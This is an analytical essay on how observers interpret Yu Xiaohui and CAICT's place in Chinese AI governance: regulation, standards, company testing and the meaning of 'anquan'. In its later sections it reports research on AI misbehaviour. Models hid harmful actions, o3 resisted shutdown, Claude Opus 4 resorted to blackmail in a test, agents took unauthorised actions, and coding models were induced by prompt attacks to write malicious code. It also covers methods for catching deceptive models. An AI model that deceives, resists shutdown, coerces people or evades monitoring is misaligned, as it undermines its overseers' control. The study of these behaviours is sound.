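# How outside observers interpret Yu Xiaohui and CAICT's role in Chinese AI governance

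## Yu Xiaohui, CAICT and the analysts who study them

Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖) is a Chinese engineer and official who ran the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) until September 2026. CAICT is a state research institute that tests AI models, helps write technical standards and advises its parent ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Foreign observers mostly mention Yu in connection with AI safety. CAICT organised the AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed in December 2024. In July 2025, Yu told an international audience in Shanghai that people could misuse advanced AI in the field of weapons of mass destruction.

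Foreign and Chinese analysts interpret this record in different ways. It may reflect real worry about severe harm from advanced AI, or it may mainly serve the ministry's job of building up Chinese industry. It may also reflect a desire for political control of information or for a seat in international talks. The interpretation depends largely on where CAICT sits in the Chinese state and on who the analyst is.

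### Yu's posts

Accounts from 2025 describe Yu as both president of CAICT (some translators write "dean") and secretary-general of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the industry body that published the commitments. CAICT used both titles in July 2025 when it announced CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025; hereafter "2025 Framework"), the revised version of the commitments.

Yu is no longer CAICT's president. On 20 September 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, appointed Yu vice minister of MIIT, according to Xinhua's list of that day's appointments and dismissals, *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026). CNR's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026) includes a short CV that describes Yu as a former president of CAICT, a former deputy secretary of its Party committee, and a current member of the CPPCC, the national political advisory body. Yu was still appearing in public as CAICT's president as late as 24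 July.

The status of the AIIA post is less clear. The CV doesn't mention the alliance, but it is only three sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence either way. Because CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, the post would probably pass to someone at CAICT eventually. It is unclear whether that has happened, or who now heads CAICT.

The older analyses date from when Yu headed an advisory institute. Yu now helps lead the ministry that the institute advises. That may make Yu more powerful, but it does not retroactively make a 2025 speech ministry policy.

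### From the ministry to the companies

In its service guide, *产品服务导册* (2021), CAICT describes itself as a research institution directly under MIIT, a "national high-end" think tank and a platform for industrial innovation. It offers governments and companies services ranging from policy advice to testing and certification. It also says it had taken a leading part in drafting 129 national and ministry documents since 2013. The academy grew out of telecommunications, and DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018) gives its earlier name as the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research.

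CAICT is usually called a "think tank" in English. *Original Source*, a catalogue entry by the Washington-based Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the term in quotation marks. The quotation marks seem right, because the term can suggest an independent institute that comments on government from outside, whereas CAICT works for a ministry and also certifies products for companies in that ministry's industries.

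Accounts of the AIIA vary more. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls it an industry body that "works closely with" CAICT. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, gives CAICT a "leadership role" in the alliance. Others write as though the alliance were part of CAICT. In the 2025 announcement, CAICT calls itself the AIIA's "secretariat unit" (秘书处单位), so the alliance is a separate body. "Works closely with" is accurate but understates the connection, because CAICT does the alliance's administrative work, and in 2025 one person ran CAICT and served as the alliance's secretary-general.

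A small example of this from June 2026 appears in *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a national engineering centre for industrial security. The AIIA had begun to set up a working group on "token services", tokens being the units of text by which AI companies meter and bill the use of their models. CAICT led the preparation with 22 organisations, including Huawei Cloud, Baidu's cloud business and the three big state telecom carriers, and then invited others to join. CAICT takes up a topic and recruits the large companies, and the result carries the alliance's name. The safety commitments took a similar path, with the AIIA launching them and CAICT then writing to the signatories to ask what they had done.

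The ministry's role is easier to see in a case outside AI. Zhu (2026), in *推进新一代通信网建设，多家通信运营商发声*, reported the launch in September 2026 of a group to coordinate China's work on optical networks. A department of MIIT provided guidance, CAICT led the preparations, and the core members include Huawei, ZTE and the carriers. But a ministry order does not necessarily lie behind every AIIA document. MIIT does not appear in the digest's item on the token group, and a secretariat with its own staff and services to offer can start projects by itself.

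Three more bodies matter here, and CAICT runs none of them:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator, with which companies must register chatbots that they offer to the public.
- TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, and it also writes AI safety standards, such as one for testing whether a chatbot's answers contain bias, private data or forbidden political content.
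- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight universities, laboratories and think tanks, including CAICT, that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries.

The 2025 Framework came out under CnAISDA's name. When DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) appeared, days before the network's launch in Paris, CnAISDA's website had broken links, no Chinese version and no named director. Its official backing became public only in July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's economic planning agency, said that its member institutions had founded it with government support. CnAISDA is still a consortium, though, so when CAICT acts in its name, other institutions have lent their names too. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a second MIIT-linked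 think tank, for example, joined Yu on stage to release the 2025 Framework.

### Anquan, frontier risk and industrial policy

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". DigiChina points out that it is used in the Chinese terms for "AI safety", "national security" and "cybersecurity". CAICT's translators used both English words, translating the single *anquan* in the Framework's Chinese title as "security and safety". The document uses the word both for encrypting a company's business data and for keeping AI out of the hands of people who would abuse it in high-risk settings. An English reader who sees only "safety" will tend to think of the second problem when the Chinese author may have meant a data leak.

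CAICT published a framework on AI *anquan* in 2018, before the present international AI safety community had taken shape, according to DigiChina, so CAICT did not necessarily adopt the word with its current international meaning. CnAISDA's English name puts safety first, while its Chinese name translates as "AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Chinese order is conventional in China because balancing development against security is one of Xi Jinping's standing themes, and the English order suits an audience at a safety summit.

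"Frontier risk" is narrower than *anquan* and means severe harm from the most capable models, especially help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system. In China, a chatbot that repeats a sexist stereotype is an *anquan* problem but not a frontier risk, while one that guides a novice through making a nerve agent is both.

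Chinese researchers study frontier risks. *Nuclear Deployed*, a March 2025 paper summarised by Concordia AI, had contributors from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, both members of CnAISDA. The team put 12 leading language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in settings such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions unprompted and then tried to cover them up, and the models that reasoned better often behaved worse. Such work shows that frontier risks are a familiar idea in CAICT's circles, but it doesn't show whether CAICT has them in mind when it writes *anquan*.

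Economists use "industrial policy" to mean state action to develop chosen industries. The optical-network group is a clear example. Its stated aims are a common technical route for Chinese companies, a stronger position in international standards, a supply chain under Chinese control and wider sales at home and abroad. Safety standards can serve some of the same aims, since a hospital or a foreign government will buy a model more readily if someone has tested it.

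For this reason, the two readings of CAICT are harder to separate than they look. A test for dangerous capabilities can both protect the public and help sell the product, and the people who design it may want both. The Framework's preamble links the two aims in its promise to "leverage high-level security and safety measures to support high-quality development". To show either that safety is only a cover for industrial policy or that the concern is sincere, an analyst has to find cases where the two aims conflict.

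### The observers

Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* from Beijing, is neither part of CAICT nor a Western observer, and it takes part in much of what it describes. Its *Special Edition* (2025) covers that year's World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, where Concordia hosted its own forum. Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of CAICT's partners in CnAISDA, had also just written a framework for managing frontier risks.

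This closeness keeps Concordia well informed. Its staff attend the meetings, read the documents in Chinese and notice when a signatory list grows by five names. It also gives Concordia a stake in the view that Chinese institutions take frontier risk seriously, because its own work depends on their doing so. Concordia's reading of CAICT is hopeful on the whole, but it also reports less encouraging findings, for instance that the companies' published safety practices were "relatively generic".

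Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, work from Chinese policy documents and dialogues with Chinese experts. They are more interested in how ideas move through the Chinese system and become rules. Singer also co-wrote a later paper on CnAISDA with the *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* team. Carnegie and Concordia are not wholly independent sources, and where they agree, it may be partly because they have listened to the same people. The two organisations co-hosted a workshop at the 2025 WAIC, with two Tsinghua centres among the other hosts, on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Its rules barred participants from attributing what they heard.

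Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese articles and reports in the newsletter *ChinAI* and adds comments. CAICT publishes mostly in Chinese, so these translations let readers check English-language claims about it against what its staff wrote.

DigiChina, at Stanford University, also publishes translations and gathers comments from specialists, who do not always agree. Its article on CnAISDA ends with a note that the analysis is the authors' own and does not represent any institution's view, so views attributed to DigiChina are those of particular writers.

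Researchers at the China Media Project study Communist Party language and information control, mainly through newspapers, slogans and censorship. They are quicker than AI safety specialists to ask what a phrase like "safe and controllable" lets the state do to speech, and have less reason to focus on biological weapons.

### How much of this is about Yu

Outside analysts pay very little attention to Yu apart from CAICT. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* recommends CAICT as a partner for work on evaluations, but its summary does not name Yu. The only CAICT official in DigiChina's article on CnAISDA is Wei Liang, a vice president who was due to speak at the launch. Concordia AI did single out Yu's remarks on weapons at the 2025 WAIC, but its list of key takeaways attributes them to "the head of a major state-affiliated think tank" and says they are significant because of CAICT's role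 in testing, policy advice and standards. The same remarks would presumably have carried less weight coming from a professor with no such institution behind them.

This literature treats Yu as CAICT's voice, and there are good grounds for going no further. Yu's emphasis changed across three appearances within fourteen months. In July 2025, at a session on AI safety, Yu called AI a double-edged sword and warned about CBRN misuse. In July 2026, MIIT hosted an Asia-Pacific meeting in Chengdu on the spread of digital technology. *中国信通院院长余晓晖：从单点技术应用向全链条生态融合是亚太地区数智化发展的趋势* (Liu and Dan, 2026) reports that Yu presented a casebook of successes there, including low-cost computing for small firms in Indonesia and a Siemens factory in Chengdu that uses AI to save electricity. Two months later Yu, newly a vice minister, opened a telecommunications fair. *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级* (Zhou, 2026) reports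 that Yu called for more computing capacity, low-orbit satellites and a faster merging of AI with telecom networks.

A profile based only on the first speech could portray Yu as worried, while one based on the other two could portray Yu as a tireless promoter. Each speech fits its occasion, as one would expect from a senior official, and Yu's colleagues may have drafted all three. The speeches are decent evidence of what CAICT and the ministry were prepared to have Yu say in public, but almost no evidence of what Yu privately believes about AI.

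## How much influence observers think CAICT has

People who write about CAICT in English nearly always call it influential but seldom say over what. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) described it as "particularly influential" among the think tanks in China's AI debate. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* calls it "a key think tank". These descriptions could refer to advising ministries, drafting standards, organising companies or speaking for China abroad, and an institute can have much influence in one of these areas and little in another.

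CAICT has influence over a decision if the decision would have come out differently without it. Observers have plenty of evidence that CAICT staff were present when decisions were made, but less evidence that they changed the outcome.

### Advice to regulators

Sheehan pictures Chinese rule-making as a funnel with four layers. Events create a problem, Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology define it, scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks debate it, and the bureaucracy turns some of their arguments into rules. CAICT belongs to the third layer. Within the bureaucracy, the CAC led on the first AI rules. It got its topics onto the agenda of the Party's Central Committee, wrote the drafts and then brought in other ministries to co-sign. CAICT's own ministry, MIIT, was only a co-signatory, so CAICT's main route to influencing these rules was through the CAC, a regulator it does not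 belong to.

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) reports that the CAC has long experience of controlling online content but limited expertise in AI. At one meeting, its officials understood so little of the technical detail that staff from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to explain it with metaphors. The CAC therefore consults outsiders, some of whom give general comments while others draft passages. It sometimes consults more than a hundred for one regulation, so CAICT shares its access with many others.

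In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) writes that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials offered recommendations and created an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that the recommendations became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer takes this as a sign that the AIIA's later AI Safety Commitments could also foreshadow policy.

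Sheehan, a colleague at Carnegie, had given a more detailed account eleven months earlier. In that account the CAC acted first, asking the AIIA early in 2019 to set up a "Cyberspace Technical Committee", which CAICT led with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms, in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for algorithms that recommend news, and by 2020 the AIIA was offering a certificate based on them.

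Some of this resembles the regulation that the CAC finalised at the end of 2021. That regulation gives some substance to a right to choose, because it lets users switch recommendations off and delete the tags an app has attached to them. It also requires companies to "actively transmit positive energy". But the CAC had already put cruder versions of both ideas into its own rule in December 2019, when the committee was less than a year old. Because the same regulator was behind both texts, the resemblance isn't evidence of which one influenced the other. The worry was also older than either text. State media had attacked ByteDance's news app Toutiao in 2017 for letting an algorithm choose the news, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of it for three weeks.

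The sources of other provisions are clearer, and CAICT isn't among them. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that its protections for delivery riders came from a September 2020 magazine exposé and the public anger that followed. The market regulator most likely asked for the clause on monopolies. The idea of an algorithm registry may have come from a legal scholar's 2016 proposal, or from a New York City directory that one expert mentioned during the consultations.

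The committee's work on deepfakes looked even less like rule-making. It asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting fakes, and it worked on ways to evaluate detection tools. Tencent seems to have had more influence on the 2022 regulation. Its research institute had promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfake", and the CAC adopted the term and a similarly broad definition.

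Sheehan concludes only that the committee let the CAC get to know the technology and try out possible rules, and that it gave outsiders a preview. That seems right. The pledge came first, and the work around it probably taught officials something about what they could ask of companies. "Foundation" is too strong for the recommendation rules and hard to defend for the deepfake ones. (The AIIA also drafted a general pledge in 2019, with principles such as that AI should "enhance well-being". It is easy to confuse with the one on algorithms, and too vague to have shaped either regulation much.)

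Singer's forecast could still be right, because a pledge can be a sign of a coming rule without causing it. But the forecast rests on a single precedent, in which the regulator had ordered the work. Singer attributes the weight of the 2024 commitments to MIIT's backing and mentions no request from the CAC. There is some continuity in staff, though. Shi Lin, the CAICT director who led the 2019 committee, also heads the AIIA's committee on safety and security governance, which the alliance founded in September 2023 partly to support policy development.

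Unlike CAICT, the CAC can withhold registration from chatbots. Algorithm registration began as a simple filing, but in 2023 officials started to accept chatbots only once they were satisfied that the models were safe enough. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the CAC and four other agencies also issued binding rules on AI companions in April 2026.

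In 2023 Sheehan expected MIIT to gain influence as regulation moved from online content to industrial and commercial uses. Companion chatbots are a poor test of that forecast because they are close to online content, which the CAC has long regulated. Yu's promotion presumably makes MIIT more likely to listen to CAICT, which would matter much more if MIIT came to write such rules.

### Standards

A national standard can matter more than a pledge because officials can use it to decide which models pass. For instance, TC260's October 2023 draft would have required a model to answer over 90 percent of sensitive prompts acceptably before a company could register it.

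TC260 has since set up a dedicated AI safety working group, announced on 20 March 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and CAICT's Wei Kai is one of four vice-chairs. The other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a security evaluation centre. TC260's priorities for the year include the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and a scheme for grading AI applications by risk.

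Wei's seat gives CAICT a formal say in this work, which most institutes don't have. But it is only one of five seats, and a laboratory that runs its own model tests holds the chair. To show influence, an observer would need to find a clause in a standard that came from CAICT, and there is none in Concordia AI's account of the group.

China does not always turn to CAICT for large-model standards either. In July 2023 the national AI standardisation group put the Shanghai laboratory in charge of its large-model team. The other members were six companies, including Baidu and Huawei, and CAICT was not on the team. When China updated its main AI safety framework in September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* again credited the new version to TC260.

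CAICT leads some drafting itself. In July 2024, for example, it announced that one of its centres would write a guide to compliance management for large models. CAICT plainly influences the text of such a guide, but the guide doesn't determine whether a model may go on the market.

### Companies

There is better evidence that CAICT influences companies. Much of it comes from Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the 2024 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps sell a product. Sheehan adds that the certificates appeal to government buyers and offer clues about where regulation is going. The programme continues,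 and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a call for companies to register for tests in June and July, with certificates to follow.

CAICT's certificates give it modest influence. It chooses what to measure, and a company that wants the certificate has to care about those measurements. This doesn't mean CAICT could make a company do something expensive that it didn't want to do. The size of the AIIA is even weaker evidence of influence. A 2021 count found more than 500 members, but most were large companies that did not specialise in AI, and joining an alliance requires little of a company.

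The response to OpenClaw, an AI agent program that became hugely popular in China in early 2026, shows how government bodies divide the work. MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. The cybersecurity emergency team followed in March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that became a hit on social media. TC260 drafted a guide to installing and using the program safely.

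The AIIA collected best practices from the cloud providers that host such agents and tested the providers' security. It could move quickly because it had already worked on the subject and, in early February, had persuaded 13 companies to sign commitments on agent safety. The alliance was useful, and Concordia AI treats its focus on cloud providers as significant. But bodies with more authority issued the warnings and the guide, and they would very likely have done so without the alliance.

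In the same issue, Concordia AI calls CAICT "one of China's most prominent government-backed AI safety testing institutions", which is a weaker claim than calling it "influential". Prominence attracts companies to CAICT, but it doesn't give CAICT the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Elmgren and Guest expect that the CAC would probably make any such decision.

### Speaking for China abroad

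Elmgren and Guest wrote their survey for foreign governments that wanted to know whom to talk to in China. To qualify, an institution needed close ties to the state and had to do research, standards or cooperation work like that of the American and British AI safety institutes. CAICT did all three. It had tested AI systems since 2018, and its publications discussed humans losing control of AI. Even so, the survey recommends CAICT only for work on evaluations. It recommends TC260 for standards, and Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for international cooperation.

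The recommendation is based on suitability as a partner, which is a poor guide to power. For example, the survey rejects the CAC as a partner because of its role in censorship, but names it as the body most likely to block an unsafe model. Elmgren and Guest also looked for candidates partly in Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports and in Sheehan's studies, so their view of CAICT is not independent of either.

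China had no official safety institute when the survey appeared, but several groups seemed to want to become one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces this competition to the founding of the British and American institutes in November 2023. In 2024, new safety bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientist Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and several websites purported to represent a Chinese institute. CnAISDA emerged from this competition in February 2025.

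Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition spared the government from choosing one organisation over the others and kept its options open. This is plausible, although Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so China may partly have copied a convenient model. DigiChina puts more emphasis on how China looked from abroad. Ten governments had formed an international network of safety institutes without China, and the lack of a Chinese institute seems to have been part of the reason. A coalition of existing bodies was an easy way to remove that obstacle.

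As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget for CnAISDA, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA did not test models itself, though CAICT and other members did so under their own names. It also placed no binding requirements on Chinese developers. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025), the same three analysts, Elmgren, Singer and Guest, still saw obstacles to "turning ambition into influence".

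CAICT was not at the centre of this light structure. The network's listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Of the four people whom Singer and colleagues profile as its builders, three work at Tsinghua and the fourth, Zeng Yi, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Singer and colleagues also suspected that the government's support came through the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, and Huo Fupeng's statement a month later is consistent with this. If they are right, the sponsor was not CAICT's own ministry. CAICT was a valued member because of its experience in testing, but it did not lead the network.

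CAICT was also missing from some of the next year's appointments and meetings. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved 40 members of a scientific panel on AI, and the two Chinese members came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Zhejiang Lab. When Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop on AI crises alongside the Munich Security Conference, its Chinese academic partners were two Tsinghua institutes. In May China and the United States launched an AI dialogue, which was still on the agenda after Xi met Donald Trump in the autumn. With the two governments talking directly, a network designed for conversations between safety institutes may have less to do, unless the governments give it the technical work.

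## What CAICT means by AI safety

Yu gave the July 2025 warning about CBRN misuse at a session that CnAISDA organised. It was the first of WAIC's main forums or plenaries to focus on AI safety. Concordia AI had already documented the safety views of many of the other speakers, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so Yu's remark stood out. Given CAICT's role, Concordia took it as a sign that "key actors" in Chinese AI safety were taking these risks seriously.

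A speech alone can't establish that CAICT takes CBRN misuse seriously. If it does, the subject should appear in its reports and tests.

Some of Yu's later statements concern more immediate problems. At the Boao Forum in March 2026, Yu urged companies to strengthen the security of large models and agents, according to GMT8 Press' *AI companies need to actively strengthen the security reinforcement of technologies* (2026). In May, Yu published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), an article on AI's frontiers and competitive landscape, in the Party journal *Qiushi*. Yu again called AI a double-edged sword, but this time cited OpenClaw's unclear permissions, leaks of sensitive information and vulnerability to malicious instructions, and then public worry about jobs.

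Yu also wrote in the article that AI was moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, had warned at that year's WAIC that systems that control their own training could escape human control. Yu was writing about competition, and argued that leading models are now replaced in weeks instead of months, so Chinese companies can catch up within one or two cycles. Because the article is about China's competitive position, CAICT's own reports are better evidence of Yu's views on nerve agents.

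### Two reports

CAICT published two long reports on AI safety within about two months, and their English titles are nearly identical except for the word "governance". The first came out on 24 November 2025. Concordia AI and Ding's ChinAI both describe it and give identical ratings for the same 15 coding models, although Concordia gives its length as 58 pages and Ding as 40. The second, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), covers safety governance in industry. Ding seems to have covered a slide version of it in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The slides and the January text share a phrase about failures of "value alignment" and the same figures on AI-generated posts blocked by the news app Toutiao.

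Concordia AI says the November report's "frontier risks" category contains "alignment resistance" and AI that develops self-awareness, with the example of agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. CAICT suggests prioritizing harms by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. Severe harms that are likely and already occur in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are common but less severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence gets medium-low priority. CAICT considers it very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature.

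CAICT ranks loss of control low but still asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its method lowers the ranking by counting "unlikely soon" and "technologically immature" separately, though they are nearly the same fact. Someone who multiplied the probability of a disaster by its size could easily rank loss of control above a chatbot's data leaks.

The judgement about likelihood is also a year old. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University discusses a British report from August 2026 on 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber tests. The actions caused no known harm, but such evidence should raise the ranking if CAICT applies its method again.

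The November report omits CBRN weapons, which Concordia AI called "surprising" given Yu's speech four months earlier. Political caution is unlikely to explain the omission, because three days after CAICT's report, the Chinese government called the risks at the intersection of AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent" in a white paper on arms control. CAICT may have little expertise in weapons, or may consider them another agency's responsibility.

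In its January report, CAICT gives the use of AI in biochemical weapons as an example of an event whose probability companies struggle to estimate, in the same sentence as job losses. It also mentions CBRN risks when describing OpenAI's safety framework. The report covers loss of control in much more detail. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of one test scenario. It then discusses ways to catch a deceptive model, such as disguising a test as an ordinary task or monitoring the model's written reasoning.

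CAICT's staff clearly know this research, but most of it is foreign. The figures from CAICT's own laboratory in the same chapter are about hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. CAICT found hallucination rates above 10 percent in language models and above 30 percent in models that also handle images or other media.

The report's outlook similarly discusses watermarks, explainable decisions, company management systems and industry-specific tests for the short and medium term. It places AI that surpasses human intelligence, and may not share people's core interests, in the "long term". CAICT also writes approvingly that global attention has moved from broad risks to the concrete ones that hold back industry. This focus fits a ministry institute whose job is to get AI adopted. CAICT still treats loss of control as a real but distant part of *anquan*.

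### What the benchmark measures

CAICT and the AIIA launched their AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first version included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", so CAICT was testing for something like power-seeking and hostility to people before most of the statements discussed here. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding followed up on it and two other Chinese benchmarks. Only CAICT's was regularly updated, but its scope seemed to be shrinking. The update for the last quarter of 2024 tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. The next update, published in May 2025, covered only hallucination.

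After finding detailed tests of coding models in the November report, Ding wrote in ChinAI that the earlier judgement had been wrong. Ding may have given CAICT too much credit in this correction. CAICT released the coding results in July 2025, at about the time of Ding's first review, so they may not have been available when Ding wrote it. The coding tests also show only that CAICT was testing for more than hallucination, not that it was still testing for power-seeking, one of the topics whose disappearance Ding had noticed.

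The tests are still serious. According to CAICT's January report, the test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. CAICT assessed nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. According to Concordia AI, non-experts who described what they wanted in words got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

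These are the closest of CAICT's published results to frontier risk, and CAICT itself warned that coding models could enable autonomous, large-scale cyberattacks. But the headline figures mostly concern whether a model will help someone write malicious code, and don't establish whether it could break into a defended network by itself. PACEbench, which Concordia AI described in the same issue, does test that. The benchmark, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners, has models attack simulated networks with several machines and real defences. None of the seven models it tested in 2025 got past defences such as web application firewalls.

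CAICT also separates content safety from dangerous capabilities in its own account of the field. Its January report lists the AIIA benchmark under "content safety", as a way to help companies stay within compliance limits. The next item covers testing whether models have reached dangerous levels of capability, and gives the American examples of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the evaluation group METR. Version 2.0 of the benchmark, from 2025, has a "frontier" dimension alongside content, protection, applications and scenarios. The accompanying text doesn't explain what that dimension tests, so the label is weak evidence that the benchmark covers dangerous capabilities.

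CAICT also reports most results without naming the model. Readers know which three companies made the 15 coding models but not which two models were high-risk. CAICT rated only four models below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high, but readers can't make a similar inference about DeepSeek or Zhipu. Outsiders also can't check whether a developer fixed a high-risk model, whether its next version did better, or whether the company was advertising a CAICT certificate for something else at the same time. One exception is DeepSeek's R1, which CAICT and Ant Group named when they found sensitive content in 6 percent of its reasoning, as ChinAI reported.

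The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) names models in some of its published assessments. CAISI (2026) judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. An American agency can name a Chinese company more easily than CAICT can, because CAICT needs Chinese companies to keep volunteering for its tests. Still, the 15 coding models were open-source, so CAICT could have tested and named them without anyone's permission.

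The 2026 test round might have answered some of these questions. The tests Ding highlighted from the announcement cover coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones, the use of agents for security work and an "AI coding autonomy rate", which CAICT classes as infrastructure. None is obviously about CBRN or loss of control, but Ding was selecting from a short announcement. CAICT planned to publicise the results but does not appear to have done so by early December.

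Other Chinese researchers have gone further in public. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) covers catastrophic and existential risks, and criticizes existing benchmarks because they "predominantly focus on known hazards". That criticism applies to most of CAICT's published results.

### Sheehan and Colville

The dispute over the word *anquan* extends well beyond CAICT. Sheehan has argued that Chinese policy documents define "AI safety" loosely and that the term has begun to cover international concerns, especially existential risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied in 2025 that this belief "deserves caution", because the Party puts political security first. Colville was also responding to Singer, who had seen a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers in the AI Safety Commitments.

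Colville's main evidence is a set of standards released in March 2025, which took effect that November. They require a developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and guard against 31 listed risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list, though some of the risks would be familiar to a Western safety team. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to unity.

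Colville also asked the chatbots, in English, for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's suggested some, including official ones.

This is good evidence of what a company must do to launch a chatbot in China. Colville goes further and infers that the standards are "probably a fair reflection" of what "safety and security" means in the AI Safety Commitments, because ten of the 17 companies that signed the commitments had contributed to the standards.

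The inference is weak. The standards came through the CAC and TC260, not CAICT. CAICT's Wei Kai became a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group a year after the standards were released. A company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to help write the CAC's test, whatever it thinks about biological weapons. It can also run one set of questions about Taiwan and another about nerve agents, and call both "red-teaming", the practice of testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. Colville mentions that two scientists who worked on the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. This seems to count against the argument, because the same people worked on both kinds of safety.

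CAICT itself provides better evidence for Colville's view. According to Concordia AI, CAICT observed in the November report that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's concern about "sensitive" content in DeepSeek's reasoning also supports Colville's view.

The list of 31 risks may also be spreading. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that another institute under MIIT had begun to build its own benchmark, covering 31 risks in five categories. The matching number suggests that the institute took the list from the standards. The institute also said that existing frameworks did not meet current needs.

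Some evidence also supports Sheehan. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* notes that China's most important political meeting of that year grouped AI safety with biological security and natural disasters as well as cybersecurity. Concordia AI also reported that Zhou Bowen, the chair of TC260's working group, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting in March 2026. By September, Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

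Sheehan and Colville disagree less than they appear to, because Sheehan's claim is about what the official term now includes and Colville's is about what takes priority. Both are probably right about CAICT. It counts loss of control and, less consistently, CBRN misuse as safety issues, but it has published far more testing on compliance, reliability and cybersecurity. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues likewise found Chinese regulators still more focused on content control than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

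### "Control" in Xi's 2026 speech

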